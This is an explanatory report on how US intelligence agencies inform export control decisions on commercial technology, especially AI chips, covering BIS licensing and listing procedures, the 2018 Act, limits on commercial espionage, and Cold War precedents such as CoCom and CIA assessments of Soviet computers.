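# How intelligence agencies analyse commercial technology sectors for export control decisions

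## What export control decisions ask of intelligence agencies

An export control is a legal rule that forbids people to send specified goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires them to get permission first. Governments apply these rules to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since 2018 the United States has used them extensively in one commercial industry, advanced computer chips and the machines that make them, with the stated aim of slowing China's progress in chips, computing and artificial intelligence (AI). To write such rules, officials need to know what foreign companies can build, what they could buy elsewhere and which of their customers work for an army. Private firms hold most of this information, and intelligence agencies are responsible for finding some of it.

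Other governments, including Japan and the Netherlands, also run export controls. But most of the public evidence on how intelligence informs these decisions comes from the United States, so this section describes the American procedure.

### Four kinds of decision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces controls on dual-use goods and licenses their export. (The State Department runs a separate system for weapons.) BIS officials decide which items to control, where to set the technical threshold and when a rule needs revising. They also grant or refuse licences for particular shipments. Together with other departments, they decide which foreign organisations and people go on the Entity List. Exports to anyone on this list need a licence, which BIS often refuses.

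In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the A100 and H100, two AI processors from the American firm Nvidia. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, cutting the speed at which chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second so that the new processors fell below the threshold. A year later BIS changed its criteria to total processing performance and performance density, which brought both under the controls. Nvidia then introduced the H20, which has fewer processing cores but fast memory. BIS imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in 2025, then in August of that year approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

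### How officials reach them

BIS began work on the 2022 chip rule in the spring of that year, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress. It used public comments from 2018 and information received in January 2022 from the National Security Council, the President's coordinating staff. Energy Department specialists helped with the technology, BIS consulted an advisory committee drawn from industry and government, and six other departments reviewed the text. BIS put the rule into force before the public comment period had ended, partly to prevent buyers from stockpiling. It therefore did without most of industry's comments on the draft and relied more on what the government already knew about the sector.

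GAO's table of responsibilities under the chip rules lists seven departments and no intelligence agency. Intelligence analysts may still have been involved, since Defense, Energy, State and Treasury all have their own intelligence offices. The public record does not show what, if anything, analysts advised about where to set the threshold.

Organisations are listed through a different process. The End-User Review Committee, which Commerce chairs, has members from State, Defense and Energy and sometimes Treasury, which contributes information but has no vote. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee votes within 30 days of receiving a proposal unless all members agree to wait. A majority can add a name, but removing one requires a unanimous vote. Under a standard dating from a 2008 BIS rule, the committee needs "articulable facts" showing that an entity has been involved in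 activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests, is involved in them now, or poses a risk of becoming involved. Those activities need not involve any controlled goods. This seems a fairly low standard. BIS made 465 additions in fiscal 2023, up from 185 in 2013, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025).

Most of the work is on licences, with about 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023. BIS's *Part 750*, the regulation that governs them, gives the bureau nine days to check an application and then approve it, say that it intends to refuse it, send it back or refer it to other departments. BIS has to consider the reliability of each party and "review any available intelligence information". On referral, the Defense Department looks mainly at national security and regional stability, the Energy Department at nuclear proliferation, and the State Department at a wider range that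 includes missiles, terrorism and sanctions. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or refusal. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.

If the departments disagree, the case climbs a ladder that President Clinton laid down in an executive order, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), in the Federal Register:

1. The Operating Committee hears the case, and its chair, a Commerce appointee, decides within 14 days.
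2. The Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of assistant secretaries, takes any appeal and decides by majority vote within 11 days.
3. The Export Administration Review Board, made up of cabinet secretaries under the Secretary of Commerce, has another 11 days and also votes by majority.
4. The President takes the last appeal.

A dissenting department has five days to appeal at each step. The time limits for all the stages add up to the 90 days that the regulation allows before BIS must resolve an application or refer it to the President. The regulation pauses the count for events such as a pre-licence check on the buyer or consultations with a foreign government under an existing arrangement, but not for an intelligence agency's inquiries. An analyst asked about an unfamiliar distributor therefore has a few weeks at best, and probably has to answer from what the agencies have already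 collected.

Officials do not always use the dispute process for its stated purpose. Some told GAO that they had recommended refusing an application to trigger a dispute, because disputes bring out information about the application that they could not otherwise get.

### What the 2018 Act requires

Before 2018, dual-use export controls rested on emergency powers because the older statute had lapsed. Congress gave them a permanent legal basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also provides for the use of intelligence at two points in the procedure.

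Section 1755 of the Export Control Reform Act, *Administration of export controls*, sets a general requirement. The President must rely on a group of officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, to identify threats that export controls could address. These officials also review and approve the criteria for putting items on the control list and people on the restricted lists. The Director heads the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies.

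Section 1758, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* in the U.S. Code, sets up a continuing process in which several departments look for technologies that are essential to national security but not covered by existing categories of critical technology. According to the full text on FindLaw, the departments draw on public information, classified information (including what the Director of National Intelligence provides), findings from the committee that screens foreign investment, and the views of technical advisory committees. They must also consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how effectively a control would limit its spread abroad. The process includes a chance for the public to comment.

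Once Commerce has controlled a technology in this way, the Secretary of Commerce must consider any information from the Director about the threat a proposed export poses, and the Director must provide such information when the Secretary asks. The section does not require the intelligence agencies to assess every application or to volunteer a warning.

Another clause concerns foreign availability, meaning whether the target country can get a comparable item from another country or make it itself. The State Department must propose each newly identified technology to the relevant international control groups. If a group has not agreed to control it after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security still justifies a unilateral American control. That decision requires judging what other countries' suppliers can provide, and the advisory committees can only partly do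 this from their members' commercial knowledge. At least half the members of the main advisory committee should hold security clearances so that they can see the relevant classified information.

### The questions analysts have to answer

The four decisions depend on the answers to eight questions. The examples are about chips, and most of the facts in them come from the Congressional Research Service.

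- What can the target do now? ChangXin Memory Technologies leads China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that an AI processor needs beside it to run at full speed, and officials need to know whether its product works.
- How much can it make? Huawei may be able to build a good Ascend AI processor and yet be unable to build many, depending on its yield (the share of manufactured chips that work).
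- Where are the choke points, the steps that so few firms can perform that denying one holds up everything after it? Some experts think high-bandwidth memory is one for the Ascend chips.
- What is available elsewhere? If an American toolmaker may not sell an etching machine to a Chinese factory, a Japanese competitor may have one that does the same job.
- Who is the end user, the organisation that finally uses the item, as distinct from the buyer on the order? Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020, and Honor, which BIS did not list, could again deal with American suppliers.
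- Where are goods being diverted, that is, moved to a user or country for which nobody authorised them? Some of the Chinese firms that BIS listed in September 2025 faced accusations of passing controlled chipmaking equipment to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker already on the list.
- How will the target respond? China restricted exports of rare earth magnets, and in July 2025 BIS dropped a licence requirement on chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing the magnets.
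- Did the control work? The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800 chips for its language model, and Nvidia had designed the H800 to fit under the 2022 threshold.

Officials setting a threshold mostly need answers to the questions about capability, choke points and alternatives. For listing and licensing decisions, they need answers about end users and diversion. When they revise a control, they need nearly all of these answers again, along with an assessment of how the target has responded.

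These questions also differ in how firmly anyone can answer them. A shipping record or a company register may settle who a buyer is, but how Beijing will retaliate can only be forecast. Judging whether a control worked is harder still, because it means comparing Chinese industry with what it would have been without the rule, which nobody can observe. GAO stated that it did not assess whether the chip rules had achieved their objectives. The DeepSeek case shows how easily the answers can be confused. The fault, if there was one, lay in the threshold, though the case looks like a failure of enforcement.

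### Which agency does what

Inside BIS, the Office of Enforcement Analysis handles most of the intelligence that bears on licences. According to BIS's *Office of Enforcement Analysis (OEA)*, the office's Strategic Intelligence Division runs the interagency Information Triage Unit. The unit gives licensing officials all-source information (secret reporting combined with open, commercial and official material) on foreign end users and the risk that they will divert what they buy. The division also helps review parties to the Entity List. Another division chooses foreign buyers for officials to check before a licence is issued or after goods are shipped.

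ODNI, which heads the US intelligence agencies, has an Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies. ODNI says the office leads the agencies' work on emerging technologies, critical supply chains and economic statecraft. One group in the office coordinates work on AI, sanctions and industrial capacity, and another leads the intelligence analysis for screening foreign investment. ODNI does not mention export controls in its description of the office, but several of the eight questions clearly fall within the subjects it lists.

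The large agencies contribute according to what they collect. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) runs human sources and writes all-source analysis, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency interprets satellite images, and Treasury's intelligence office tracks financial flows. There is little public detail on what any of them does for export controls. The best account is *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (Chung, 2025). Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer, argues that these agencies could map smuggling routes, expose shell companies, track end users with ties to China's security services and spot suspicious payments before a licence is issued. According to Chung, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly gets this help ad hoc, as single reports by email, in briefing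 books or over the phone. Chung's case for reform may colour this description, but Chung has worked on the intelligence side.

Congress has tried to make contact between the intelligence agencies and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more regular. A December 2023 provision of the U.S. Code allows but does not require the Director of National Intelligence to lend civilian staff to BIS. Those staff must know about countries such as China and Russia and fields such as illicit procurement, financial intelligence and supply chains.

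The executive branch followed in July 2025, when the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for "a new effort led by DOC", the Department of Commerce, to work with intelligence officials on enforcing chip controls worldwide. The effort would monitor developments in AI computing to cover every country or region through which chips might be diverted. BIS would then step up its checks on buyers where the risk was high, especially in countries where it has no export control officer. The plan gives the agencies a role in detecting diversion, but not in judging whether a threshold is in the right place or whether the controls are slowing China down. Chung notes that it contains little about implementation.

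### Advising and deciding

Intelligence agencies advise on licences but do not decide them. The 1995 order gives the CIA's centre on weapons proliferation non-voting seats on the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, and gives the Director of Central Intelligence, then the head of the intelligence agencies, a non-voting seat on the Review Board. No intelligence agency sits on the End-User Review Committee. On paper, the 2018 Act includes the Director of National Intelligence among the officials who approve the criteria for the lists, but the departments still decide individual cases.

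The arrangement makes sense because the order tells the Review Board to weigh foreign policy and the domestic economy along with national security and the spread of weapons, and intelligence analysts have no special expertise in what a lost sale is worth. Commerce has a mandate both to promote exports and to protect technology, and Chung thinks better intelligence can ease the tension between these goals but will not remove it. The White House approved the sale of the H20 chip, for example, and could have done so even if it had fully accepted an agency's assessment of what the chip would do for Chinese AI developers.

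When a control misses its target, the public record seldom shows whether the analysts got it wrong, whether nobody asked them, or whether officials heard the right answer and chose to do something else. The rules, the comments on them and the names on the Entity List are public, but the threat information that the Director sends to Commerce generally is not. BIS keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign parties on a classified site, and the list of priorities that steers intelligence collection is also secret. Under the BIS licensing regulation, even applicants whom the bureau intends to refuse learn the specific reasons only to the extent that disclosing them would not harm US security or foreign policy.

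## How the work differs from assessing armies and weapons: practitioners' accounts

American intelligence agencies have spent most of their history studying foreign governments and armed forces, and some people who have led parts of them think they are much weaker at studying companies. At a Washington conference in May 2024, Casey Blackburn, who led ODNI's economic security office, said that national security analysis was very short of "business acumen". Beth Sanner, who had spent several decades in the agencies, said they had no one who really understood mergers and acquisitions. The Washington Times (2024) reported both remarks.

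Intelligence analysts estimated the output of foreign arms factories long before anyone thought of restricting AI chips, so it is not obvious how much of this work is new.

### Counting missiles and counting chips

Analysts counting a country's long-range missiles can use satellite photographs of silos under construction, because silos are large, fixed and slow to build. A new missile also has to be flight-tested before its owners can rely on it, and foreign radars can track the test and show roughly how far the missile flies. Analysts still make mistakes, particularly about mobile launchers and what a government plans to build next, but they are counting separate objects with a single owner and an obvious purpose.

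Suppose an official at BIS wants to know how many AI processors Huawei can get from Chinese factories next year. A satellite image shows the size of a factory and perhaps an extension under construction, but not the yield, which is the share of chips that work. A factory where a fifth of the chips work looks the same from above as one where two thirds do. Engineers can buy a finished processor and take it apart to see how advanced the manufacturing process is, but one working chip is poor evidence of how many others the factory produced.

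The factory can also switch products, because many of the machines that make phone processors can make AI processors too. Its output therefore depends partly on how managers divide capacity among customers, which they may change within months. The finished processor might go to a bank, an internet company or an army research institute, and nothing about the chip marks it as military.

Cost also matters in a different way. If a missile costs twice what its designers promised, the government may still buy it. A chip company whose processors cost twice as much as a competitor's will normally lose customers, unless the state subsidises it or an export control removes the competitor. To judge whether the company can keep producing, an analyst has to follow its prices, market share and backers. The shortage that Sanner described would make this harder. When Huawei sold Honor in 2020, officials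 had to judge whether the two companies had really separated, and knowing a lot about phone hardware would not have helped them much.

The limits of a commercial sector are also harder to define than those of a missile programme, which has a limited number of design offices and plants. Martijn Rasser, a former CIA officer and managing director of the data company Datenna, told The Washington Times that the company was tracking 500,000 Chinese entities that had sold to the military, registered in a military procurement database or done research with some link to defence. About 800 Chinese entities were on the various American restricted lists at the time. Rasser thought one could probably make a national security case for listing most of the 500,000, but recommended cutting the number to about 2,000, which was still about two and a half times the number on the official lists. His position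 at Datenna gave him a reason to stress how much there was to track.

Private companies hold most of the relevant information, and many of them are outside China. An advanced chip factory, for example, may depend on Dutch lithography machines and Japanese chemicals. In September 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said competition with China called for different expertise and intelligence targets because so much of this information is in the private sector, MeriTalk reported. The knowledge has also spread around the world. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the American share of global research and development has fallen from more than two thirds in 1960 to less than one third today.

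Assessments of commercial technology also go out of date faster. Missiles take years to develop and stay in service for decades, so a two-year-old estimate may still be useful. But the threshold that BIS set for AI chips in October 2022 lasted only a year before BIS changed its criteria. The CIA's own technology purchases used to take longer than that. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe said that a purchase took as long as 24 months, followed by at least nine months of security checks, and that the whole process often lasted three years or more. He was describing how much had improved, since the goal is now six months for most purchases. At the old pace, a tool ordered when the first chip rule came out would not have been ready when BIS revised the rule a year later.

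The biggest difference is probably that an estimate of a commercial industry can change the industry it describes. A missile estimate goes to people who plan defences or need warning of an attack, and it doesn't alter the missiles. An estimate of a chip industry may lead to a rule that deprives the industry of machines. Its companies then stockpile, redesign their products or look for other suppliers, and Chinese toolmakers gain customers who used to buy American machines. Within a year or two the estimate may be wrong because officials acted on it, so analysts need two forecasts, one with the control and one without. They may also lose information because of the control, since an American supplier that can no longer service machines in a Chinese factory no longer sees what goes on there.

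### How much of this is new

Much of the contrast is a matter of degree, because military analysts also study industry. During the Second World War, Allied economists estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. Missiles are also made in factories, with suppliers, costs and defective parts. Specialists in nuclear proliferation have spent decades tracking dual-use equipment through front companies, and Chung cites counterproliferation work as proof that intelligence and law enforcement can cooperate on such cases.

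Intelligence agencies also used open sources during the Cold War. CSET notes that the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a now-defunct American operation that monitored foreign media, has a reputation as a major asset of that period. CSET says the agencies have since neglected open sources in favour of secret collection, and that their work on foreign science has concentrated on military matters. If that is right, part of what officials call a new challenge is to recover a skill that the agencies let lapse. CSET has a stake in this argument, because it wants the government to set up a separate centre for open-source analysis of science and technology.

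An export control can change the industry being assessed, which looks like a difference in kind from military analysis. Military estimates can have a similar effect over the long run, when one side builds more weapons because of an estimate and the other side responds. But Washington can change a Chinese chip factory's output directly, because American firms supply some of what the factory runs on, whereas the United States does not supply its rivals' missile factories.

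The presence of American companies in the sector also changes the work. The value of a control depends on how far Chinese firms lag behind American and allied ones, so somebody has to compare them. According to CSET, the legal authorities in Title 50, the part of the U.S. Code that governs intelligence, discourage the agencies from making such comparisons, known as net assessments. That affects military analysis too, but the Pentagon knows what its own forces have, whereas companies such as Nvidia and Intel hold the information about American chip capabilities.

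### How far to trust the officials' accounts

Blackburn and Sanner were not neutral observers. Blackburn, who was building up a new office, warned the conference that waiting a few years to work these things out would put the agencies "another five years behind". One would expect some urgency from someone in that job. Sanner had already left government, and one of her examples counted against her. She recalled rejecting an employee's proposal to take a graduate business degree at an Ivy League university, and said she knew she could not have kept the employee from leaving for the private sector anyway. This is fairly good evidence that the agencies, or at least the part Sanner knew, had trouble keeping people with business training.

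Politicians and officials from both parties have since made similar complaints. When Ratcliffe was confirmed in January 2025, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, questioned the agencies' record of monitoring technology, according to The Washington Times (2025). In written answers to the senators, Ratcliffe promised to prioritise tracking China's programmes in emerging technology. That July, Ellis conceded in an interview with The Washington Times (2025) that the agencies had not watched technological and economic targets effectively enough. The record Ellis described mostly belonged to earlier leaders.

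As a remedy, Ellis mainly wants more people with scientific and technical backgrounds, whereas Blackburn and Sanner complained about a lack of business knowledge. An engineer can judge whether a claimed yield is plausible, but may be no better than a missile analyst at reading a company's accounts.

The agreement among outside experts is less impressive than it looks. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, argued in *Intelligence in An Age of Data-Driven Competition* (2022) that understanding rivals' technologies and the organisations that field them was as important as understanding their political and military institutions. In the same paper, SCSP proposed a national centre for techno-economic intelligence, meaning intelligence on foreign technologies, firms and supply chains as sources of national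 power.

SCSP also ran the conference at which Blackburn and Sanner spoke, and it employs Chip Usher, a former senior CIA executive who called for more techno-economic intelligence in The Cipher Brief's *China Keeps Breaking Barriers on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article from early 2025, recommends a centre with almost the same name as the one SCSP had proposed. The article's main criticism is that most collection and analysis still goes to traditional threats. These accounts may all be right, but they are not independent of one another.

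Claims about what the agencies knew are even weaker. Amy Zegart, a Stanford academic who had advised SCSP on its 2022 report, said in the Hoover Institution's *China's AI Breakthrough* that the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the CIA but not Stanford's computer scientists. The Cipher Brief article is more careful and acknowledges that secrecy makes it hard to know how much the agencies had noticed.

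On 5 December 2026 Ratcliffe said that the CIA had been monitoring China's attempts to acquire advanced American chip technology, according to The News International's *CIA chief John Ratcliffe backs Nvidia investigation, warning of China's AI ambitions* (2026). His statement does not show how well the agency does this. In the remarks these outlets reported, none of the speakers named an export control that went wrong because analysts did not understand business. Their testimony is good evidence of what senior people worried about and wanted to change, but not of how often a poor understanding of business led to a bad decision.

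### The rule against commercial espionage

The main public text on when American agencies may steal a foreign company's secrets is *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (Federal Register, 2022), an executive order that President Biden signed on 7 October 2022, the day BIS announced its first big chip rule. It covers signals intelligence, which means intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Under the order, collecting foreign companies' trade secrets or private business information is "not a legitimate objective" if the purpose is to give American companies or business sectors a competitive advantage. Agencies may collect such information "only to protect the national security" of the United States, its allies or its partners.

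Suppose the NSA intercepts ChangXin's yield figures for high-bandwidth memory. It could pass them to BIS to inform a decision on whether to restrict a tool that ChangXin needs, but it could not collect them to help the American memory maker Micron plan its prices. A restriction on ChangXin might still help Micron, but the order does not seem to forbid that, because its wording concerns the purpose of the collection, not who eventually gains.

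The order also lists twelve legitimate aims for signals intelligence, and economic competition is not one of them. To target a company, an agency has to connect it to a listed aim, for instance by showing that a foreign government controls it or that it poses a current or potential threat to national security. This is easy for a state arms manufacturer, probably not very hard for SMIC, and harder for a privately owned start-up that writes software. Sanctions evasion is on the list only where it relates to another of the aims. The President can add aims, and can keep them secret if publishing them would put national security at risk, so outsiders cannot be sure the public list is complete.

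Part of the ethical case for the rule is that American officials accuse China of stealing trade secrets for its companies, and the accusation would be much less persuasive if the CIA did the same for Intel. Sharing stolen secrets would also be unfair at home, since an agency with a stolen chip recipe would have to choose which American company to give it to.

In practice, the distinction can look unclear. Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025) describes the CIA's top priority as China, and in particular helping American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" in fields such as AI and chips. That wording is close to what the order forbids, but the article quotes Ellis directly only on the advantage. The CIA can also help companies without giving them anyone's secrets, for example by warning them about foreign spies or by informing export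 controls.

The government has long banned corporate espionage, which could inadvertently benefit some companies, but it also has a legitimate need for technical intelligence on what its adversaries can do. Chung thinks the unclear boundary between the two makes the agencies too cautious and slow to commit resources to enforcing export controls. Chung considers the problem manageable and wants policymakers to clarify the boundary.

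The order still appears to be in effect. It underpins an arrangement for transferring personal data from Europe, which the Insights Association's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework is Still Working Despite SCOTUS Ruling* describes as in force after a Supreme Court decision of June 2026. MLex's *PCLOB staff finds US implemented proper intelligence policies* (2025) reports that staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that the agencies had implemented the order properly. How the agencies apply the commercial clause to a particular company remains secret.

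### Talking to American companies

Some of the people who best understand Chinese chip factories work for the American companies that supply them, but intelligence analysts cannot contact them freely. According to The Cipher Brief, analysts must clear "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before contacting people in American industry, because the agencies regard such contact as "foreign intelligence collection" and review it strictly. The article describes many of these constraints as outdated and self-imposed. If so, the agencies could relax some of them without waiting for Congress.

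Ratcliffe admitted in June 2026 that the CIA "hasn't always been the easiest agency to work with", citing its security requirements and its poorly coordinated approaches to companies. The agency has since set up an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of access. But Ratcliffe was talking mostly about buying and adopting companies' technology. It is unclear whether the new office makes it easier for an analyst to ask a toolmaker about its Chinese customers.

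Chung expects some companies to suspect that spy agencies will misuse proprietary information they have given to BIS, which could make them slower to report possible violations. Chung proposes that BIS keep its dealings with industry apart from the staff who work with intelligence agencies, and that the reports companies file to comply with the rules not feed into intelligence tasking. Inspectors general could check that everyone respected the separation. This might preserve trust, but it would keep analysts away from some of the information they most need. They would have to discount some of what companies volunteer in any case, since a firm that wants to keep selling to China will tend to emphasise how easily its customers could buy elsewhere.

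### Studying companies in allied countries

To judge foreign availability, officials have to know what companies in places such as Japan and the Netherlands can make, and some of these companies compete directly with American ones. Suppose the NSA intercepted a Japanese toolmaker's plans for a machine that does the same job as an American product. BIS could conclude from the plans that a purely American control would fail. Diplomats might then press the Japanese government for a matching restriction, which would stop the Japanese company from taking its American competitor's lost sales. The order allows collection for national security wherever the company is, but the Japanese government would be hard to persuade that commercial advantage had played no part.

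The order also requires agencies to consider less intrusive sources, including diplomatic and public ones, and to prefer them where they are available, feasible and appropriate. With an ally, the obvious alternative is to ask for the information. Chung recommends a standing arrangement for sharing intelligence on AI with the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, because the existing channels are narrow and ad hoc. None of the four belongs to the Five Eyes, the close intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

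Chung argues that quiet intelligence channels have made some governments more willing to share information about illicit activities such as chip smuggling. Those governments may be less forthcoming about one of their own companies that has broken no law and wants to keep its Chinese customers.

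## What the Cold War record shows

American intelligence analysts did much of this work against the Soviet Union and its allies, and enough of their papers are now public to show how. Western governments coordinated their restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), formed in 1949. Its members agreed on lists of strategic goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and the early lists even covered typewriters. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, point out that no treaty bound the members and that only the United States controlled the re-export of its goods from other countries.

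In January 1988, CoCom's 16 members agreed to tighten enforcement and shorten the list of controlled exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*. CoCom dissolved in 1994. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, each country applies the common list at its own discretion, according to a U.S. House of Representatives report.

### From industry studies to licence opinions

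CIA economists worked on export controls from the early 1950s. *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* (Noren, 2001) recounts that their office published dozens of encyclopedic industry studies in that decade, partly to find weak points that an embargo could exploit. A paper on tyres described shortages, poor quality and backward factories, but concluded that the Soviet Union could probably build modern tyre-making machines by copying Western ones. Studies of other industries also found no important vulnerabilities. By the middle of the decade, a briefing for President Eisenhower credited the controls with some "retarding effect" but noted that the bloc's supplies of many listed goods had improved markedly.

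The work then narrowed to a shrinking list of strategic goods and came to closely resemble today's support for licensing. In May 1970 analysts advised the Advisory Committee on Export Policy (a committee of that name still hears licence disputes) on why the Soviets kept trying to buy gear-cutting machines from the American firm Gleason. The machines were "crucial" to modernising truck production, and every plant that wanted them planned to build more all-wheel-drive vehicles, the kind best suited to an army. A 1973 memorandum on Soviet semiconductors, sent to the Commerce Department's export control director, listed inferior equipment that the Soviets hoped to replace with foreign models.

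Analysts also told the licensing committees what buyers could get from countries outside the control system, which could decide whether a restriction was worth having. In a 1961 paper, they judged that an embargo by the United States alone would be ineffective because it sold so little to the bloc. An embargo that included NATO and Japan might deny the bloc about $4 billion of goods, but it would hurt mainly in the first six months, before the bloc could find other suppliers.

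### The committee of 1981

In 1981 this work came under the Technology Transfer Intelligence Committee, an interagency body that answered to the Director of Central Intelligence. Its members came from the intelligence agencies and other parts of government, such as Commerce and the Customs Service, according to *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology* (1991), a review by a panel of the US National Academies. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the deputy director, warned the agencies in the memorandum that set up the committee, *Technology Transfer Organizations*, that its success would depend heavily on the calibre of the people they sent.

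The committee had two subcommittees. One had existed since the 1950s and dealt with communist visitors to the United States. The other was new and handled export licences and suspected diversions. Both met monthly, and their working groups met more often. The committee managed some long interagency papers, but according to the CIA's *Technology Transfer Intelligence Committee (TTIC)*, much of its work consisted of agreed opinions on proposed visits and exports. It could not approve or refuse anything. Another declassified CIA paper describes the agencies' part in stopping losses as "very limited", since only the FBI among them had any enforcement role.

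When the Senate opened hearings in May 1982, Senator Sam Nunn said that successive administrations appeared to have given export control enforcement too little attention and money. Senator William Roth wanted the intelligence agencies to help enforcement officers identify the technologies the Soviets most desired, so that they would not waste effort on the rest. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982) records both statements. The CIA's *Report of the Technology Transfer Intelligence Committee Working Group on Intelligence Support* (1982) shows that, in the same week, an interagency group was still working through a 1980 report on how intelligence and enforcement should communicate.

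Nobody knew exactly how many people did this work, so the committee's chairman tried to find out that summer. The result was the CIA's *TTIC Survey of Technology Transfer Resources* (1982). The agencies had to estimate because the intelligence budget had no line for technology transfer, and the FBI did not take part. The chairman did not expect adequate resources until fiscal 1985, but members' candid estimates of what they needed for 1983 exceeded what the agencies planned to have in 1985. Most of the shortfall was in analysis. The figures are redacted in the public copy, so they cannot be compared with today's.

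### Documenting what the Soviets acquired

The best evidence on Soviet acquisition of foreign technology came from a KGB officer, code-named Farewell, who in 1981 gave the West detailed information about the Soviet collection programme, including internal documents. An earlier National Academies panel reviewed this evidence in *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987).

The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission ran the programme. Weapons designers submitted requests for particular blueprints, test equipment and machines, and the commission reportedly drew on a fund of about half a billion rubles to meet them. It approved more than 200,000 rubles for selected American research papers on missile defence. It counted more than 3,500 requests as fully satisfied between 1976 and 1980, about half the total. Soviet and East European intelligence services met 60 to 70% of these. Two ministries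 reported saving about $800 million in research, or over 100,000 years of scientists' work.

The panel treated these documents with caution because the officials who wrote them had reason to exaggerate their success. But the savings figures probably left out capital costs, so they may have been too low.

The Soviets estimated that about 70% of what they acquired in the West was subject to export controls. The share was apparently much the same in 1981–85, when Western rules were tighter, but this is weak evidence of whether the tightening worked. It may have had little effect, but a longer control list also covers more of the same goods, so the share could have held steady even if total acquisitions fell.

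The panel also complained that analysts did not distinguish clearly enough between espionage (the theft of classified information and military items), the diversion of dual-use goods, and legal purchases. This matters because a licensing system can do very little about espionage. Senior Western intelligence officials thought espionage had helped the Soviet military most, but the panel concluded that Soviet successes in espionage could not justify changes in the controls on dual-use products.

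The agencies published some of what they knew, partly to warn Western companies and governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reported to Congress that the CIA expected Soviet efforts to increase in fields such as computers, microelectronics, lasers and radars. Papers written to raise an alarm are not the best sources for a balanced account, although the Farewell documents support much of the alarm.

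### Judging what the technology added to weapons

The agencies found it much harder to show what the Soviets did with their acquisitions. The 1987 National Academies panel found that the agencies could say with relative certainty only "on rare occasions" that Western dual-use technology had contributed substantially to a Soviet military development. Usually they had fragments of evidence, such as a report that a factory had installed a Western machine. The Defense Department had commissioned a study of how much the Soviets saved by acquiring Western technology and what it cost the West to respond. The panel and the experts it consulted found the study's method and conclusions unconvincing.

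The technology the Soviets had was also a poor guide to how they used it. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) describes a complete factory that a Japanese firm handed over in Yerevan in December 1976. The factory made plated-wire memory, an early and very rugged kind of computer memory, and was rated at 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, less than 5% of its rated capacity for that period, apparently because Soviet metals were so poor. Galeev and Sastry describe Soviet archives in which a truck plant, military factories, the state tourism operator and the Olympic committee all pursued the same IBM computer.

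The 1987 panel therefore thought that losing a few units of most products would rarely matter much militarily. It made an exception for "keystone" equipment, meaning machines that make other things in quantity, such as precision grinders for ball bearings.

The best-known case fits this exception. In 1983 and 1984 the Soviet Union obtained advanced milling machines from Toshiba Machine of Japan, with controls from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg, and used them to mass-produce quieter naval propellers. The 1991 National Academies panel concluded that the propellers had made it substantially harder for the United States to track Soviet submarines.

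Even in this case, nobody established the size of the damage. In *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, the American diplomat Darrow Godeski Merton notes that an estimate of $30 billion, for machines that had cost $17 million, depended mainly on the claim that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet. Merton considers that claim exaggerated.

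### One estimate in full: Soviet computers in 1985

The CIA's 1985 paper on computers is also a good example of a finished estimate. The secret, 33-page document came from the agency's scientific and weapons office and used information available up to November 1984. It assessed how far Soviet general-purpose computers lagged behind American ones and how the gap would change over the rest of the decade.

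Analysts measured the Soviet lag in each type of product by counting the years between an American company's first delivery of a model and a Soviet factory's first delivery of one that did the same job. This was unusually easy because the Soviets mostly copied American designs. Their main series of large computers, Ryad, followed IBM's System/360 and System/370, and their main minicomputers followed models from Hewlett-Packard and the Digital Equipment Corporation.

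| Technology | Estimated American lead |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor working memory | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
| Mainframes | 7 to 8 years |
| Large multi-user and real-time software | 5 to 10 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |
| Supercomputers | first American delivery in 1976, no Soviet one expected before 1985 |

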